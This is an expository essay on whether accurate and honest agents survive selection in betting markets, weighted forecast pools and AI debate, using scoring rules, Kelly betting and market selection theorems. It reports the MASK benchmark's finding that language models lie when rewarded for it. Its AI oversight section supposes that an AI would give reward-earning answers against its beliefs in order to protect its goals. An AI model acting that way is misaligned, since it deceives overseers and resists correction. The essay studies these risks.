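# Do truthful agents survive selection in markets, ensembles and debate?

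## What it means for a truthful agent to survive selection

Suppose a company averages the probability forecasts of ten AI models, giving each model equal weight at the start. Every week the company compares the forecasts with what happened, awards each model points, and shifts weight toward the models that earned more. After a year, a few models have nearly all the weight.

The company has set up a selection rule, which turns agents' payoffs into their shares of wealth, weight, copies or influence in the next round. Financial markets apply one to traders, and an AI developer applies one when it keeps the version of a model that users liked best. An agent vanishes if its share shrinks to zero in the long run, and survives otherwise. The company presumably hopes that the surviving models will be those that know the most and say what they believe. Economists, statisticians and biologists have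 worked out conditions under which that happens, and cases in which the truthful agents vanish instead.

### The selection rule

In its simplest form the rule is a line of arithmetic:

new share = old share × payoff ÷ average payoff

The average weights each agent's payoff by its current share. If a model holds 10% of the pool and the average payoff for the week is 50 points, earning 80 raises its share to 16% and earning 30 lowers it to 6%. Small advantages compound, so a model that earns 1% more than a rival every week doubles its share relative to that rival in about seventy weeks.

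Biologists call this the discrete replicator equation. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) matches it term by term to Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when evidence arrives. The old share corresponds to the prior probability, the payoff to the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis, and the new share to the revised probability. Shalizi (2009) independently found the same correspondence in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. So if the company sets each model's payoff to the probability that model had assigned to what then happened, the weights change exactly as the probabilities of ten rival hypotheses would under Bayes' theorem.

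The correspondence between selection and Bayesian updating has a limit. Harper points out that in Bayes' theorem the evidence for one hypothesis does not depend on how popular the others are, whereas in the replicator equation an agent's payoff may depend on the whole population. A trader's profit, for instance, depends on prices, which depend on who holds the money. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) extends the Bayesian reading to continuous time, where evidence for an agent builds up at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average, but this is evidence of the agent's payoffs, not its truthfulness. Harper also proved that selection brings a population steadily closer to any nearby evolutionarily stable state, meaning a mix of agents that can resist invasion by newcomers, but the theorem does not require that mix to include any truthful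 agents.

A great deal therefore depends on what plays the part of payoff.

| Setting | What agents have shares of | What plays the part of payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Wealth | The return on money saved and staked |
| Weighted pool | Weight in the average | A score that compares forecast with outcome |
| Contest | Prizes, or places in the next round | Rank, with nothing for those below the cut |
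| Vote | Influence over the chosen answer | The number of others who gave the same answer |
| Trained population | Copies, or habits that training strengthens | Approval from a judge, user or customer |

In a market or a weighted pool, predictions are eventually compared with what happened. Voting doesn't require this comparison, and training a population of agents often relies on a judge's opinion of an answer instead of checking whether it is true.

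### Accurate, calibrated and honest

An agent is accurate if its beliefs are close to the true probabilities. It is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. It is honest if it reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is accurate. An agent can easily have one of these properties without the others, though people use the three words almost interchangeably.

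*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while the other says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days that get a 50% forecast, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Real forecasters can also achieve calibration by quoting the base rate. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a forecast of Seattle's temperature on 4 July that repeats the historical record for that date. Such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often too vague to be useful. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that more refined forecasts let people fit their decisions to their own needs.

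A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is miscalibrated, because it rains on all of the 75% days, but it separates wet days from dry ones perfectly. It is plainly better than the forecaster who says 50% every day. Someone else can also easily correct its forecasts. Foster and Hart's procedure replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that received the same forecast, which soon turns 75% into 100%. This relabelling would not help the forecaster who always says 50%. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration whatever the weather does, and so without knowing any meteorology. A selection rule that rewarded only calibration could not tell an expert from someone using Foster and Vohra's procedure.

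A forecaster can also have accurate beliefs but not report them honestly. For example, it may correctly believe that rain is 90% likely but announce 70% because it would lose clients if a bold forecast failed. The selection rule acts only on the forecasts it reports.

For language models, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked each model a factual question several times in a neutral way and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as drafting a press release, and checked whether its statement contradicted the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. These models date from early 2025, and few of the frontier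 models released since have a reported score, according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*. Differences in fine-tuning probably explain much of the correlation, so it should not be read as a law of scale. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models automatically become more honest as they become more knowledgeable.

### Measuring accuracy and paying for it

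The usual measure of how far an agent's beliefs are from the truth is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true probabilities of the possible outcomes are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the agent's are q₁, q₂ and so on, then

D = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

D is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It is zero when the beliefs match the truth and positive otherwise. If the true chance of rain is 70%, an agent who believes 50% has a relative entropy of about 0.08 nats, and an agent who believes 90% has about 0.15, although both are off by twenty points. The error toward certainty produces a larger relative entropy here, and an agent who is sure of rain has an infinite one because it has ruled out something that can happen. In Foster and Hart's alternating weather, the calibrated forecaster who always says 50% has a relative entropy of 0.69, and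 the miscalibrated one who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days has 0.29.

The person running a pool can't observe the true probabilities, so payments can depend only on the forecast and the outcome. A scoring rule is a formula for such a payment. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment.

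The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An agent's expected score falls short of the best possible one by exactly its relative entropy, so over many forecasts this score ranks honest agents by accuracy. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Here a low score is good. (Both sign conventions are in use, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) warns; it also reports that the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic one.) A forecaster who believes 70% and reports r expects a Brier penalty of

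0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is smallest at r = 0.7. Saying 100% would raise the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

The Brier score is also the sum of two penalties, one for miscalibration and one for failing to sort the days. The forecaster who always says 50% gets penalties of 0 and 0.25, and the one who says 75% and 25% gets 0.0625 and 0. The second forecaster is better and has the lower total, which is why Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the Brier score.

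Some payment rules look reasonable but are not proper. Suppose the company pays r points if it rains and 1 − r if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects 0.3 + 0.4r points, and maximizes this by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery show that "skill scores", which rescale a forecaster's average score against a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the original score is proper.

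### Three questions that come apart

When people say that competition favours truth, they may mean that accurate agents survive, that honesty remains each agent's best policy, or that the combined output (the market price, the pooled forecast, the winning answer) is accurate. None of these guarantees the others.

In the earlier example, the company pays each model the probability it put on what happened. If the models all report honestly, weight flows toward the accurate ones, for the same reason that a statistician's confidence does. Suppose one model with a tiny share believes that rain is 70% likely, while the pool's average forecast is 50%. If it reports honestly, its share grows by a factor of 1.4 when it rains and shrinks to 0.6 of its size when it does not, an expected factor of 1.16. If it reports 100%, its share doubles when it rains and disappears when it does not, an expected factor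 of 1.4. Exaggerating therefore maximizes the model's expected weight next week but makes it less likely to survive until next year. Even under a single rule, the survival of accurate agents and the reward for honesty depend on different things.

A pool's combined output can be accurate even when none of its members is. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%, and a pool contains one model that forecasts 70% and another that forecasts 30%. Neither forecast is accurate, but their average is exactly right, so removing either model would make the output worse. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) found something similar with opinion surveys, where a weighted mixture of language models' answers matched human opinion better than any individual model did. In its simulations, competition among models with the wrong goals reliably helped the user, provided that some mixture of those goals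 came close to the user's own. This condition matters because no mixture can cancel an error that every model makes in the same direction.

In markets, the survival of accurate traders is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate prices. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, built a market in which traders with correct beliefs lose all their wealth and prices become accurate anyway, and cites earlier models in which the inaccurate traders vanish but prices stay wrong. These results are a reason for caution about proposals like *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which would have language models trade on the probability that a claim is true. The paper argues that trading rewards truthful contributions and so improves the market's accuracy. That may be right, but the reward for truthfulness and the improvement in accuracy need to be shown separately.

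### From firms to AI oversight

The idea that competition selects for good judgement comes from an argument about firms. Critics of economic theory in the 1940s complained that real managers do not make the calculations that textbooks attribute to them. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that they do not have to, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. He gave the example of thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might think they chose it with foresight.

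Milton Friedman used the argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Paul Cootner applied it to forecasts in 1964, arguing that traders who predict prices better than average grow richer, so their predictions have more influence on the price. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces this history and calls the claim the market selection hypothesis. Alchian's own version was more modest than Friedman's. Success is relative to the actual competitors, so "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits", and it can also be luck. In Massari's extreme example, a fair coin is tossed t times and each of 2ᵗ traders is certain of a different sequence. With ten tosses, one of the 1,024 traders is bound to predict every toss correctly, despite having beliefs that no sensible person would hold.

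Alchian also distinguished survivors that had adapted to their environment from those the environment had merely "adopted", like the travellers who happened to take the road with petrol. Reweighting ten fixed models is adoption, because it can only select among the models already there. If all ten shade their reports, no reweighting will produce an honest one. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, stress the same limit for firms. Training changes the models themselves, so it can produce an honest model where there was none, but it can also teach an honest model to shade.

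Designers of AI oversight have taken up the question because they expect to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Some of their proposals set models against one another, for example in a debate before a judge, and rely on incentives to bring out the truth. According to the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the attraction is that developers could use an AI they trusted to be honest to supervise or design other models. The agenda also notes that in most of the economics, a trader's preferences stay fixed while the market redistributes money, whereas reinforcement learning (training by reward) can change an AI's goals in response to what it has just done. An AI that knows this may want to protect its goals, and would then have a reason to give whichever answer earns the reward, whatever it believes.

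## Betting markets: why wealth flows to accurate traders

The company in the forecasting example had to choose a formula for awarding points, but a betting market doesn't need one because traders' gains and losses follow from their own bets. Under fairly simple conditions, those gains and losses reward accuracy just as the logarithmic score does, even though nobody in the market intends them to.

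### A market with two tickets

Suppose a market sells two kinds of ticket every week. One pays $1 if it rains on Saturday and the other pays $1 if it stays dry. One ticket of each kind together always pay $1, so if a rain ticket costs q dollars, a dry ticket costs 1 − q dollars. The chance of rain is the same every week, whatever happened in earlier weeks. Trader i has a fixed belief pᵢ about that chance, owns a share wᵢ of the money in the market, and ignores the effect of its own bets on the price.

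A trader that puts a fraction x of its wealth on rain and the rest on dry weather will have x/q times its old wealth if it rains, and (1 − x)/(1 − q) times if it doesn't. Putting everything on whichever ticket looks cheap would maximize its expected wealth, but it would then lose everything the first time it was wrong, like the model that exaggerated its forecast to 100%.

Kelly betting, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly, maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth instead, and so its long-run growth. The trader picks x to maximize

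p ln(x/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − x)/(1 − q))

The price term does not depend on x, so the trader only needs to maximize p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x), which is largest at x = p. This expression is also the expected logarithmic score of a forecaster who believes p and reports x. The trader therefore does best by staking its honest belief, p, whatever the price.

The bets in turn determine the price. When it rains, the holders of rain tickets collect all the money in the market. Trader i had put wᵢpᵢ on rain, so it collects wᵢpᵢ/q. These payouts have to add up to the whole, which is 1, and so

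q = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derive this formula along with the rule for how wealth changes:

if it rains, new wᵢ = wᵢ × pᵢ/q

if it stays dry, new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − q)

In words, each trader's wealth changes by a factor of belief divided by price, for whichever outcome occurred.

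Suppose two traders start with $50 each and bet weekly on whether it will rain on Saturday, when the true chance of rain is 60%. The accurate trader believes 60% and its rival believes 70%, so a contract that pays $1 if it rains is priced at 65 cents. If it rains on the first Saturday, the accurate trader ends up with $46.15 and the rival with $53.85. If it stays dry, they end up with $57.14 and $42.86. The rival makes money in six weeks out of ten but loses in the long run, because a dry week costs it $7.14 and a wet week earns it only $3.85.

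### Why the more accurate trader wins

To see this in general, divide one trader's new wealth by another's. The price cancels. The ratio of trader a's wealth to trader b's changes by a factor of pₐ/p_b in a wet week and (1 − pₐ)/(1 − p_b) in a dry one. If the true chance of rain is π, the average weekly change in the logarithm of the ratio is

π ln(pₐ/p_b) + (1 − π) ln((1 − pₐ)/(1 − p_b)) = D_b − Dₐ

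where Dₐ and D_b are the relative entropies of the two traders' beliefs. (Write ln(pₐ/p_b) as ln(π/p_b) − ln(π/pₐ), do the same for dry weeks, and the two relative entropies appear.) By the law of large numbers, the total change divided by the number of weeks approaches this value. So if trader a is more accurate, its wealth relative to b's grows without limit, and b vanishes. Other traders can push the price around as much as they like without affecting this.

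So if only one trader has the right belief, that trader ends up with all the money and the price approaches the true probability. If nobody is right, the least wrong trader ends up with all the money and the price stays wrong forever. Blume and Easley work through a similar market in their 2008 survey and conclude that selection cannot make the market do better than its best-informed trader.

In the example, the drift is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.0226 nats a week. A lead of 100 to 1 is 4.6 nats, so the better trader needs about 204 weeks on average, or nearly four years, to build it. Each week moves the log ratio by −0.154 or +0.288, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Over 204 independent weeks, the standard deviation grows to about 3.1 nats around the expected 4.6, enough for luck to leave the worse trader ahead in about 7% of runs. After 1,000 weeks, the chance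 that the worse trader is ahead is below one in a thousand.

Traders with small errors lose their share of wealth much more slowly. For beliefs near the truth, relative entropy is roughly the square of the error divided by 2π(1 − π), so halving the error makes selection about four times slower.

| Rival's belief (truth: 60%) | Relative entropy, in nats | Time to an average lead of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
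| 90% | 0.311 | 15 weeks |
| 70% | 0.0226 | 204 weeks |
| 65% | 0.0054 | 16 years |
| 61% | 0.0002 | 420 years |

A weekly market eliminates a badly mistaken trader within months, but takes several lifetimes to eliminate one who is off by one percentage point. This is a serious limitation if the selection rule is supposed to distinguish between agents that are all quite good.

The drift also doesn't help when two traders are equally wrong. The two models in the earlier pool forecast 70% and 30% when the true chance was 50%. In a betting market they have the same relative entropy, so the log ratio of their wealth wanders without drift. If they start with equal wealth, the 70% trader holds about 93% of the money once there have been three more wet weeks than dry ones, and the price rises to 0.67. Blume and Easley show that in such a tie each trader's share comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely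 often. Both survive, and the price, which began at the correct 0.5, keeps swinging between values near 0.7 and 0.3.

Relative entropy is also the only measure of accuracy that matters here, and other measures can rank traders differently. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes an event with three outcomes whose true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. Market prices imply 80%, 10% and 10%, while a forecaster gives 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster beats the market on the Brier score but loses money with Kelly bets, about 28% of its wealth a round on average. The derivation above predicts this loss. The forecaster gave only 4% to the most likely outcome, so its relative entropy is 2.09 nats, compared with 1.46 for the prices. Something similar seems to happen in practice. Gu and colleagues cite a leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into trades,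 where every agent lost money even though several had beaten the market on standard scores.

### The market as a Bayesian

The rule for updating wealth is the replicator equation again, with each trader's belief as the payoff and the price as the average payoff. It therefore matches Bayes' theorem, where wᵢ is the prior probability that trader i's belief is correct and wᵢpᵢ/q is the revised probability after rain. The market price therefore comes to reflect past outcomes even if no trader changes their belief.

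Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who began with equal wealth. Each bettor's belief about the probability of an event was drawn at random between 0 and 1. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. By then the traders with beliefs near two thirds were the richest, and the distribution of wealth almost perfectly matched the probabilities that a statistician with no prior opinion would assign after seeing the same results. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event.

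A real market's outcomes may not resemble coin tosses with a fixed bias, and the initial distribution of wealth is rarely a sensible prior. The price nevertheless comes with a guarantee that needs neither assumption. Define the log loss of a forecast as minus its logarithmic score. Let L be the market price's total log loss over some number of rounds, and Lᵢ trader i's. Each round multiplies trader i's wealth by belief over price, so by the end it owns

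wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ)

where wᵢ is its starting share. No trader can own more than everything, so this number is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

for every trader, including the best one. The left side minus Lᵢ for the best trader is the market's regret, meaning how much worse an aggregator has done than the best single agent in its pool. With 100 equally rich traders the regret is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, over the entire history of the market. Spread over 1,000 rounds this is less than 0.005 nats a round. The bound holds even if an adversary picks both the forecasts and the outcomes. (Pools of forecasters whose weights grow by multiplication obey a close relative of it.) It is a guarantee about keeping up with the best trader present, however, and if that trader is hopeless the market may be too.

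Most serious bettors stake less than the Kelly amount, often because they don't fully trust their own estimates. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fraction λ of the Kelly stake is the same as making a full Kelly bet on the belief λp + (1 − λ)q, where p is the trader's estimate and q is the market's. Traders have good reason to defer to the market in this way, since in the online contest ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

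But deference also protects traders who are wrong. Once the price has settled near the true 0.6, a trader who believes 0.7 and bets a fifth of the Kelly stake behaves as if it believed 0.62, and loses wealth about 27 times more slowly. When Beygelzimer and colleagues ran their simulation with everyone betting a fifth, wealth remained much more evenly spread after 150 rounds. The price also kept fluctuating, as if each round counted 4% less than the one after it.

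The derivation assumes that every bet is settled before the next one is placed. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) extends the price formula to bettors who still hold earlier bets on the same event when they place new ones, as happens when forecasts change during a match or an election campaign.

### Traders who are not Kelly bettors

Few traders follow the Kelly rule exactly, so the result would matter little if it depended on their doing so. Blume and Easley (1992) found that it partly does. In their model, all traders save according to the same rule, and those who maximize the expected logarithm of the next period's outcomes end up with all the wealth. If nobody does this, the winners need not be the most accurate traders. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) proved that the most accurate traders win even then if traders choose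 how much to save and are equally patient.

*The Market Selection Hypothesis* (Beker, 2016) presents the theorem, which assumes that markets are complete, meaning traders can bet on every possible outcome separately or achieve the same thing by trading repeatedly. It also assumes that each trader maximizes its expected utility according to its own beliefs, that all traders discount the future at the same rate, and that the resources they receive stay within fixed bounds. If at least one trader eventually predicts accurately, then under these assumptions, with probability 1, every trader who eventually predicts accurately survives and every other trader vanishes.

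Sandroni's condition that a trader "eventually predicts accurately" applies to its beliefs about the whole future, not just the coming week. Suppose it rains every week, and in week t a trader believes the chance of rain is 1 − 1/t. Its weekly forecasts approach the truth, and by week 1,000 it is 99.9% sure of rain. But Beker points out that it always gives zero probability to rain continuing forever, which is what actually happens, so it fails the condition. From the second week on, its wealth relative to a Kelly bettor who is certain of rain shrinks by factors of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, whose product after t weeks is 1/t. If its doubts faded faster, as 1/t², it would lose half its relative wealth and keep the rest. Survival depends on whether the total cost of a trader's errors is finite, and forecasts can converge to the truth too slowly for that.

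Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the theorem to every Pareto-optimal allocation, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Equilibria of complete markets have this property. Blume and Easley also let traders differ in patience, measured by a discount factor, and showed that whether a trader survives depends only on its discount factor and beliefs.

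The discount factor, β, is the weight a trader gives to consumption in the next period relative to this one. A trader with logarithmic utility saves a fraction β of its wealth each period and consumes the rest, so its wealth changes by a factor of βp/q instead of p/q. Repeating the earlier calculation, the log ratio of two traders' wealth drifts at the difference between their survival indices, where

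survival index = ln β − D

and D is again relative entropy. In the basic model, only traders with the highest index can survive. Patience can therefore make up for error. Suppose the accurate trader in the rain market has a discount factor of 0.95 and the rival who believes 70% has one of 0.98. Their indices are −0.051 and −0.043, so the rival takes everything and the price converges to 0.70.

Risk attitudes are missing from the index, which is surprising, since a timid trader and a reckless one with the same beliefs will place very different bets. The explanation lies in what an efficient allocation requires. Let c be a trader's consumption after t rounds and u′(c) its marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from a little more consumption. Let P be the probability the trader had given to the entire sequence of outcomes so far. For any two traders,

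u′_b(c_b) ÷ u′ₐ(cₐ) = constant × (βₐ/β_b)ᵗ × Pₐ/P_b

Otherwise both traders could gain by agreeing in advance to exchange consumption in that situation for consumption in another. The logarithm of the right side grows each round, on average, by trader a's survival index minus trader b's. If a has the higher index, the ratio on the left, b's marginal utility divided by a's, goes to infinity. Trader a's marginal utility cannot fall to zero, because the amount it can consume is limited, so trader b's must go to infinity. Blume and Easley assume that marginal utility goes to infinity only as consumption approaches zero, so b's consumption must approach zero.

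Trader b eventually disappears under both of the utility functions considered here, but at different speeds. If both traders are equally patient and a already owns nearly everything, then with logarithmic utility, where marginal utility is 1/c, b, who believes 70%, loses about 2.2% of its consumption a week. With marginal utility of 1/c², which describes someone more averse to risk, b loses about 1.1% a week.

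Blume and Easley also explain this in words in their 2007 article. A trader who is sure that the chance of rain each week is 70% is also sure that, over an endless run of weeks, it will rain in 70% of them. This trader considers futures in which it rains 60% of the time impossible, so it would willingly give up all its wealth in those futures to have more in the ones it expects. A trader who believes the chance is 60% is happy to make the exchange, and both think they have gained wealth without giving anything up. If it then rains 60% of the time, the first trader loses all its wealth to the second.

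Having the highest index is necessary for survival but doesn't guarantee it. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey shows that when traders differ in patience and there are at least four possible outcomes, a trader tied for the highest index can still vanish. Beker and Emilio Espino found in 2011 that for some kinds of prior belief that the two theorems do not cover, a trader who never learns survives even though another one does learn. Blume and Easley also found that in incomplete markets, a trader with correct beliefs can be the one who vanishes.

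### Traders who learn

The traders so far have mostly had fixed beliefs, but sensible traders learn from what happens. Blume and Easley proved that even when several Bayesian traders all eventually learn the truth, wealth still shifts to those with fewer parameters to estimate.

Suppose two traders bet on a long series of matches that can end in a home win, an away win or a draw. One assumes, correctly, that home and away wins are equally likely, so it only has to estimate the probability of a draw. The other makes no such assumption and has to estimate two probabilities. After t matches, a typical estimate of a probability is off by an amount proportional to 1/√t. Relative entropy scales with the square of this error and is about 1/(2t) nats per parameter for the next match. Over t matches these losses add up to about ½ ln t, which grows without limit, but very slowly. The trader with the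 extra parameter therefore falls behind by a factor that grows like √t, so its relative wealth falls to about a tenth of its previous value each time the number of matches increases a hundredfold.

The survival index doesn't capture this, because both traders' relative entropies shrink to zero and their indices become equal. The result is also somewhat uncomfortable, since the winner predicts better only because it assumed something true before it had any evidence. If home wins had been more common, its relative entropy would have stayed above zero and it would have lost exponentially fast to the more open-minded trader.

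Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, found the same trade-off in a contest between Bayesians and no-regret learners. A no-regret learner makes no assumptions about how outcomes arise, and guarantees that its average shortfall against the best fixed betting rule, chosen with hindsight, goes to zero. Computer scientists usually count this as success, but it may not be enough in a market, where a trader survives only if its total shortfall, measured in log wealth, stays within a constant of every competitor's. The total shortfall of a good no-regret algorithm grows like ln t, whereas a Bayesian's stops growing if its finite list of hypotheses includes the true one, so the Bayesian ends up with all the money.

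If a Bayesian's list of hypotheses leaves out the truth, even narrowly, it keeps making the same small error and eventually loses its whole share of wealth to any no-regret learner. The same happens if the list includes the truth but the Bayesian makes tiny random mistakes each round in how heavily it weighs old beliefs against new data. Easley and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian could either stop the weight on any hypothesis from falling too close to zero, so that it can recover if the world changes, or run a no-regret algorithm alongside and switch to it if its own results fall too far behind. Without such precautions, competition among learners favours traders whose initial assumptions were right over traders who were prepared to find out what was true.

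### A test with language models

These mathematical results assume idealized traders, and language models might bet quite differently. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested some of the predictions on agents running Claude Opus 4.8, and published the predictions and pass marks before the runs.

In one part of the experiment, the agents had to guess a hidden state of three random bits, which had eight equally likely values. Depending on the version, they saw different bits, overlapping pairs of bits, the same bit, or a bit through a sensor that was wrong 10% of the time. Each agent then gave a probability for every state. Qian measured how much information an agent claimed to have by the average relative entropy between its stated probabilities and the equal probabilities it started with. He then calculated how fast the agents'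 wealth would grow if they bet those probabilities against one another in a shared pool. The theory predicts that two agents' growth rates differ by as much as their information does. The largest deviation from this prediction was 0.046 nats, just within the limit of 0.05 that Qian had set.

This result is weak evidence about markets. The equality is an identity for agents that apply Bayes' theorem correctly, and Qian computed both sides from the same stated probabilities. The test could fail only if the agents' probabilities were badly calibrated. It shows that Opus 4.8 can work out simple probabilities from a clear description, which the theory requires.

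In a variation on this part, one agent saw a coin toss unrelated to a hidden bit, and another saw whether the coin matched the bit. Neither observation alone helps predict the bit, but together they reveal it. Both agents sensibly reported even odds. A betting pool pays agents for what they can predict by themselves, so neither would have earned anything, even though a single instance of the model that saw both observations recovered 0.62 of the 0.69 nats available.

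Qian also ran live markets, in which agents saw their own signal, their wealth and the previous odds, and divided their money among the eight states. Three agents observed the same bit through sensors with error rates of 0%, 10% and 25%. After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect sensor had at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs, as the theory predicts. The perfect sensor is worth 0.325 nats a round more than the next best, or 13 nats over 40 rounds, which is a lead of more than 400,000 to 1. In one run the other two agents did not finish in the predicted order, because both had nothing left.

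Another failed prediction was that two agents with identical information would end with equal wealth. In two of the four runs that Qian could score, they split their combined wealth unevenly, with 75% and 25% in one run and 37.5% and 62.5% in the other. Qian attributes this to randomness in the model's answers and its tendency to bet everything on the states it thought possible. One stray bet put an agent behind the other, and it never caught up. This fits the earlier point about ties, since equally accurate traders have no tendency to return to equal wealth once luck has separated them. Wealth can therefore be a misleading way to judge AI agents, because a large gap after 40 rounds may reflect a single unlucky sample.

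The experiment was small, with one model, three traders to a market and five runs of each. In the first attempt, 64% of the market bets were unreadable because the agents used up their allotted space on reasoning, and the software's substitute bets drove the results. Qian fixed the fault and ran the market again. The agents knew exactly how reliable their sensors were, paid no fees, and had no strategic reason to bet anything other than what they believed.

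## How inaccurate traders survive in markets

Real markets only roughly satisfy the assumptions of Sandroni's theorem, such as complete markets and equal patience. When an assumption fails, an inaccurate trader can survive, usually because it saves more than the accurate trader or stakes its money more sensibly.

### Inaccurate traders who save more

The simplest way for an inaccurate trader to survive is to be more patient than its rivals, because the survival index weighs patience against error. In the rain market, where the true chance is 60%, a trader who believes 70% can keep up with an accurate rival by consuming 2.8% of its wealth each week while the rival consumes 5%. A trader who believes 61% needs to save only an extra 0.02% of its wealth each week, so among fairly accurate traders, saving can easily matter more than accuracy.

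Even an exact tie with more patient traders, though rare, can ruin an accurate one. Suppose an accurate but impatient trader has the same index as several patient traders, whose errors lie in different directions around the truth. When some outcomes have come up more often than expected, the patient trader who overestimated them gains on the others. The accurate trader keeps a sizeable share of wealth only while every outcome has come up about as often as expected. Blume and Easley treat the deviations from the expected counts as a random walk. With two or three possible outcomes, the walk keeps returning to near zero, and the accurate trader keeps recovering. With four or more, it can drift away and never return, in which case the accurate trader's share of wealth shrinks toward zero and prices stop coming close to the true probabilities.

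In incomplete markets, optimism can have the same effect as patience. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two traders buy an asset from a third. The asset always returns $2 for every $1 invested. One buyer knows this, while the other is certain that it will return $3. They are equally patient, start with equal wealth and have the same utility function, with marginal utility 1/√c. A trader with these preferences saves a fraction β²R of its wealth, where R is the return it expects, and Blume and Easley set β² to 1/8. So the accurate trader saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both then earn the true return of 2, which leaves the accurate trader with half of its previous wealth and the optimist with three quarters. In period t, the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth is

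1 ÷ (1 + (3/2)^(t−1))

This is 50% in the first period and 2.5% in the tenth.

The accurate trader knows the optimist is wrong but cannot bet against it. In a complete market, the accurate trader could sell the optimist a claim that pays only if the asset returns $3. In exchange, the optimist would gladly give up its wealth in the outcome that actually occurs.

The example also depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, savings don't depend on the expected return, so the two traders would stay level. With marginal utility of 1/c², the optimist would save less, because it expects to be rich anyway, and it would lose to the accurate trader. Incomplete markets therefore remove the penalty for being wrong, and whoever saves more wins, which isn't always the optimist. In 2006, Beker and Chattopadhyay found that a patient trader with correct beliefs could also vanish in a market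 with only money and one risky asset, and that beliefs did not determine who vanished.

Risk attitudes drop out of the survival index only if total resources stay within fixed bounds. Suppose instead that the economy grows at a rate g and that a trader's marginal utility is 1/c^γ, where γ is its relative risk aversion. Then the index becomes

ln β − D − γg

which matches the formula in Blume and Easley's survey, apart from a term that is the same for everyone. Say the traders bet once a year and the economy grows by 3% a year. An accurate trader with γ = 2 loses 0.06 from its index because of growth. An equally patient rival who believes 70% and has γ = 1 loses 0.03 because of growth and 0.0226 because of its error, so the rival ends up with everything.

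Traders with a high γ dislike uneven consumption. If they expect to be richer later, they consume more now and save less. Blume and Easley point out that this would happen even without uncertainty, so it is a little misleading to call it an effect of risk aversion. Hongjun Yan worked out the general result in 2008. In a shrinking economy, traders with a high γ have the advantage.

If everyone has the same γ, the growth term cancels and accuracy decides the outcome again. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that markets eliminate less accurate traders as long as either total resources or relative risk aversion stays bounded. Otherwise, survival depends on how large forecast errors are compared with risk attitudes.

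It can fail, for example, if both traders have marginal utility e^(−ac), so that their relative risk aversion rises as they get richer. The log of the ratio of their marginal utilities is then a times the gap in their consumption. As before, this log grows by D a round on average, so the accurate trader's lead grows linearly. But the economy grows exponentially, so the lead becomes a negligible share of total consumption, and each trader ends up consuming about half. In the rain market, the price would stay at about 65% forever, which comes from the geometric mean of the two beliefs.

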